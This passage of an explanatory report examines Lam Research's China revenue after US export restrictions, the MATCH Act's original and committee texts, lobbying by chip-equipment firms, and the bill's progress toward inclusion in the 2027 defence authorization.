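One of Freifeld's sources said US suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were equipping a new fab or one that was moving to more advanced chips. How much of that Lam would lose is unknown. Lam's shares fell 3.1% on the day of the report, less than KLA's or Applied's.

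### China revenue after the new restrictions

Lam Research reported that China supplied 43% of its revenue in the September 2025 quarter, which ended two days before BIS published the affiliates rule. On its October 2025 call, while the rule was in force, the company forecast that the share would fall below 30%. Zacks reported this as a forecast for 2026. Belcourt's summary of the January call gives a looser range, from the low 30s to the high 20s percent.

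The shares in the table come from Lam's quarterly results and, for September 2026, from EconoTimes. The total for March 2026 is Lam's fiscal 2026 revenue minus revenue from the other three quarters.

| Quarter | Total revenue | China's share | China revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $5.32bn | 43% | $2.3bn |
| December 2025 | $5.34bn | 35% | $1.9bn |
| March 2026 | $5.8bn | 34% | $2.0bn |
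| June 2026 | $6.72bn | 26% | $1.7bn |
| September 2026 | $8.22bn | 35% | $2.9bn |

China's share of Lam's revenue fell in the June 2026 quarter mostly because revenue grew elsewhere, although the drop seemed to bear out Lam's forecast. If China revenue had stayed at its March level, the share would still have fallen from 34% to about 28%. The Hua Hong letters, which went out early in the June quarter, may have contributed to the small fall in China revenue. But in the next quarter, China revenue rose by about two-thirds to $2.89 billion, the highest for any quarter since the October 2022 rule.

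China accounted for about 32% of Lam's revenue over the first three quarters of 2026. Lam expects revenue of about $8.6 billion in the December quarter. For the full-year share to end below 30%, China would have to account for no more than about 25% of that, or $2.2 billion. This is possible, since the share was 26% in the June quarter, but revenue from China would have to fall by about $0.7 billion from the September quarter.

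In its filing for the September quarter, Lam said US licensing requirements had reduced its China revenue and might reduce it further. Sales figures alone are not enough to check this claim or Lam's 2022 estimate.

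## The MATCH Act and Lam's lobbying

The Commerce Department wrote the restrictions Lam has faced since 2022 and can relax them, as it did when it suspended the affiliates rule. The MATCH Act, a bill from spring 2026, would put equipment controls into law for five years. It would also press the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to adopt the same controls, and apply US rules to their companies if they refused. By early December 2026, congressional leaders planned to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

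Representative Michael Baumgartner of Washington and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, both Republicans, sponsored the bill. Its cosponsors come from both parties and include Senator Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, according to With Honor's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

### The bill as introduced

The original text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have banned sales of certain machines to all of China. These included cryogenic etch machines, tools that etch or fill through-silicon vias, machines that deposit cobalt, and immersion lithography machines, which print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer. The ban applied to every model, regardless of performance. It exempted existing foreign-owned fabs, so Lam could have kept supplying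 the South Korean memory makers' fabs in China.

The bill would also have cut off Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC, YMTC and CXMT from anything the US could control, including spare parts and service, even at fabs that made only older chips. It would have done the same to every Chinese company that makes chipmaking equipment. This went well beyond the existing rules, under which CXMT could still buy many machines for older chips.

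US officials would have had 150 days after the bill became law to persuade allies to adopt matching controls. They could have extended the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking concrete steps to comply. They would also have had to bring US controls on American companies up to the new standard within the same 150 days.

If an ally still refused, officials would have had to extend US jurisdiction to its machines, using the logic of the foreign direct product rule. The bill's definition covered any foreign machine that contained controlled American content, or even one chip presumed to have been made with US technology. Officials could also restrict the American components that a foreign toolmaker needed. Either method would override the exemption that BIS now gives Japan and the Netherlands. A toolmaker could try to design American parts out of its machines, but would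 have great difficulty finding chips made without US technology.

### What changed in committee

On 20 April 2026 Baumgartner proposed a replacement text for the bill to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It was milder in several ways that mattered to Lam.

| | As introduced | Committee substitute |
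|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Immersion lithography | Banned throughout China | Presumption of denial throughout China |
| Cryogenic etch, through-silicon-via tools and cobalt deposition | Banned throughout China | No longer named |
| Servicing at covered facilities | Licence required, applications denied | Licence required |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | All facilities covered | No longer named |
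| Chinese toolmakers | Covered | Covered |

Cryogenic etch machines could still come under a countrywide control. The substitute kept on its list the machines that already needed a licence for all of China, and it required officials to review each year whether to add other equipment, based on whether China makes a comparable machine in high volume. If officials decided that China could not yet do this for cryogenic etch, they could add those machines without a new vote in Congress.

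The substitute is ambiguous about servicing. It attached a presumption of denial to exports but only a licence requirement to servicing. It also required officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". This could mean the same standard as exports, which would restore most of the original ban, or the same standard in the US and allied countries.

The substitute would have covered Hua Hong's fabs only if they made advanced chips. About a week later, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had ordered a halt to some shipments to two Hua Hong sites. The department had therefore used its existing powers to do part of what the revised bill no longer required.

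Two additions to the bill protected American toolmakers. One prohibited officials from using the deadline extension in a way that left allied controls weaker than US ones or harmed US companies' technological lead. The other specified that the bill did not require unilateral controls that allies did not match in practice, though BIS could still impose them under its existing powers.

### Why Lam has interests on both sides

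Lam needs a licence to supply or service listed Chinese fabs, and Tokyo Electron generally does not. This difference can also affect sales of unrestricted machines, because a Chinese fab that expects to use a machine for ten years has good reason to prefer a supplier that is less likely to stop servicing it.

If Japan matched the US restrictions, much of this advantage would disappear, but Lam would not gain the sales that Tokyo Electron lost, because neither company could freely supply the listed fabs. Lam would benefit mainly because Tokyo Electron would have less revenue to spend on research and fewer chances to establish its machines in new Chinese production lines. Lam might also gain if Chinese memory makers fell behind and Samsung or Micron expanded instead, since both are Lam customers.

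Countrywide bans would cost Lam more directly, because much of its China revenue presumably comes from machines that need no licence. The original ban on cryogenic etch would have hit one of Lam's most advanced products, but the immediate loss might have been modest because the technique is used mainly for 3D NAND, and YMTC has been on the Entity List since 2022. The ban on through-silicon-via tools could have cost more, because makers of ordinary camera sensors use them too. Cutting off CXMT completely could have cost more still, depending on how much it buys from Lam.

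The controls on Chinese toolmakers would favour Lam. The substitute required officials to consider restricting electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place, and the radio-frequency generators and matching networks that power a plasma. Etch machines need all of these parts, so a Chinese company that could no longer buy good foreign versions would find it harder to compete with Lam.

The substitute suited Lam much better than the original because it removed the explicit bans on some of Lam's products, kept the pressure on Tokyo Electron, and still restricted supplies to Lam's Chinese competitors.

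### What lobbying disclosures can show

Disclosure filings cannot show whether Lam's lobbyists obtained these changes. US law requires companies and lobbying firms to report each quarter how much they spent or earned, which subjects and bills they lobbied on, and which parts of government they contacted. They do not have to disclose what they asked for or which lawmakers they met. They report one total for all subjects, so the amount spent on lobbying for or against a particular bill is unknown.

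A lobbying filing that lists the MATCH Act doesn't show which provisions the company supported or opposed. This is a serious limitation in Lam's case, because Lam had reason to lobby both against the ban on cryogenic etch and for tougher rules on Tokyo Electron.

The Gallagher Group, a firm in Alexandria, Virginia, registered Lam as a lobbying client effective August 2020. In 2022, Lam made its board's nominating and governance committee responsible for overseeing the company's political activity. The committee reviews Lam's policy on political spending at least once a year, along with its payments to trade associations.

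Spending by Applied Materials, Lam's largest American competitor, gives some idea of how lobbying in the industry has grown. Applied Materials (2026) reported spending $1.21 million on lobbying in 2021, $1.91 million in 2022, $1.99 million in 2023, $2.41 million in 2024 and $3.34 million in 2025. The 2025 total is four times what it spent in 2018. Export controls are one plausible reason for the increase. Another is the CHIPS Act, which Congress passed in 2022 and which offered the chip industry tens of billions of dollars in subsidies. Applied also lists tax and research policy among its other interests.

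Trade associations make Lam's lobbying harder to assess. SEMI, which represents chip equipment and materials companies worldwide, lobbied in 2026 on federal money for semiconductor research and on a programme to promote American AI exports. Nobody can assign a share of SEMI's lobbying to Lam, and their interests do not always match. SEMI's members include Japanese and European companies, so it can much more easily oppose controls in general than ask Congress to impose American rules on Tokyo Electron.

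Micron's interests are simpler. Tighter equipment controls would slow its Chinese competitors, CXMT in DRAM and YMTC in NAND, and Micron has no equipment sales to lose. The best public argument for its side is that subsidised Chinese companies could flood the memory market, drive down prices and discourage investment elsewhere, leaving American data centres dependent on Chinese suppliers. Micron's position is awkward for Lam, because Micron is an important customer and CXMT may be one too.

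A filing from Micron's headquarters address in Boise, Idaho, reports $670,000 in lobbying expenses for April through June 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). Applied spent an average of $835,000 a quarter in 2025. The $670,000 covers every subject the filer lobbied on, so it does not measure spending on the MATCH Act.

### The sponsors and the allies

Supporters of the bill focus on lithography. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that lithography machines are the easiest part of China's AI supply chain to control, because few companies make them and the makers' engineers must service them constantly. It says ending this service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. The group also wants to close the gap between US and allied rules, which it believes has let China's chip industry keep advancing.

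The argument about the gap is strong, because if a fab can replace an American supplier with a Japanese one, Lam loses a sale and the US control may do little to slow the fab. SMIC still makes 7-nanometre chips even though the US restricted servicing at advanced Chinese fabs in 2022. BIS licences for some sales to SMIC may help explain this, but so may the continued supply of foreign machines and service.

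But the case for controlling lithography applies only partly to etch and deposition, where Lam has several foreign and Chinese competitors. Controls on etch equipment require more governments to cooperate, and they will lose their effect sooner if Chinese machines improve.

*美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that the Dutch government calls the bill an unacceptable extension of American jurisdiction. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, objects that allies should negotiate export controls rather than have them imposed. China provides about 20% of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls could reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10%.

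The Dutch objection also matters in practice because the US depends on the Dutch government to enforce the ban on EUV exports, probably the most effective equipment control in place. Threatening an ally may produce quick compliance with one set of rules but make the ally less willing to help with the next. Supporters can reply that years of negotiation have left the gap open, and that a deadline gives allies a reason to act. The original bill also let officials lift the American controls on an ally's exports once that ally had adopted equivalent ones.

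Japan could make the same case about its right to set its own export policy. Its lithography companies, Nikon and Canon, would come under the same pressure to comply as Tokyo Electron. Japan would also have to consider Chinese retaliation, and it is more exposed than the US because it is near China and trades closely with it.

### Do controls speed up China's replacement of foreign machines?

US toolmakers argue that export controls can defeat their own purpose. A Chinese fab that can buy from Lam has little reason to risk an unproven local machine. If it loses access to Lam's tools, or fears it soon will, it has to try Chinese suppliers' machines. Those suppliers then gain revenue and, more importantly, experience fixing problems on a working production line.

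Market shares are consistent with this, since Chinese toolmakers more than doubled their share of the home market between 2020 and 2023. Lam's main Chinese competitors include AMEC, which specialises in etch, and Naura, which makes both etch and deposition machines. Naura's 2024 revenue was about 30 billion yuan ($4 billion), roughly two-thirds of Lam's China revenue in fiscal 2024, although some of it came from other products.

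But Beijing was trying to replace foreign machines long before the October 2022 rule. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan followed a year later. By then, the Chinese company AMEC was already a credible supplier. In 2015, after SEMI requested a review, BIS removed a control on certain plasma etch machines because it found that AMEC could supply comparable machines in sufficient quantity.

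If the controls were the main cause of Chinese toolmakers' growth, that growth should have accelerated once the controls began. Naura's revenue roughly tripled between 2018 and 2021, from 3.3 billion to 9.7 billion yuan, and tripled again by 2024. AMEC's revenue roughly doubled in the first period, from 1.6 billion to 3.1 billion yuan, then tripled to 9.1 billion by 2024. AMEC's growth accelerated, while Naura's growth rate barely changed. This is only a rough test because the US had already put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, and because Chinese fabs' total spending on equipment rose sharply after 2021.

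Lithography also weakens the industry's argument. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, which should have given its companies a very strong incentive to replace them. Yet they have made much less progress in lithography than in etch. How hard a machine is to build seems to matter more than the incentive to replace it.

Most plausibly, Beijing provided the money and the ambition, and the controls then brought Chinese toolmakers more customers. Lifting the controls might therefore slow China's effort to replace Lam's machines, but it would not end it. The industry's argument is strongest for ordinary etch and deposition machines, for which Chinese companies can already offer an alternative. It is weaker for machines that China cannot yet make well, and for the foreign components inside Chinese machines. So far, replacement has not reduced Lam's sales in China, where its revenue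 reached a post-2022 high in September 2026.

### From committee to the defence bill

By mid-July 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators planned to add all three to the NDAA. China objected that the bills threatened global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

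The White House opposed the bills too, according to Semafor. In August three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, urged House Republican leaders to keep them in the final defence bill, the NDAA. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions.

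On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the three bills to the defense bill. This was the first time he had signalled support for them, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee handles export controls in the Senate, and Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the negotiators needed.

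The version under negotiation appears to combine parts of the two House texts. Allies would have 150 days to comply, as in the original bill, instead of the substitute's 240. But foreign companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than face an outright ban, Faisal reported. The shorter deadline would bring Lam's competitor Tokyo Electron under similar rules sooner. It is not yet clear whether the final text also restores the ban on cryogenic etch machines. Negotiators were expected to publish it within days.

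Congress aimed to vote before its holiday recess. It has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, and a president could stop the MATCH Act only by vetoing the entire defence bill. A senior European official cited by 葉 said that when European officials complained, the White House told them only that Congress was acting on its own initiative.
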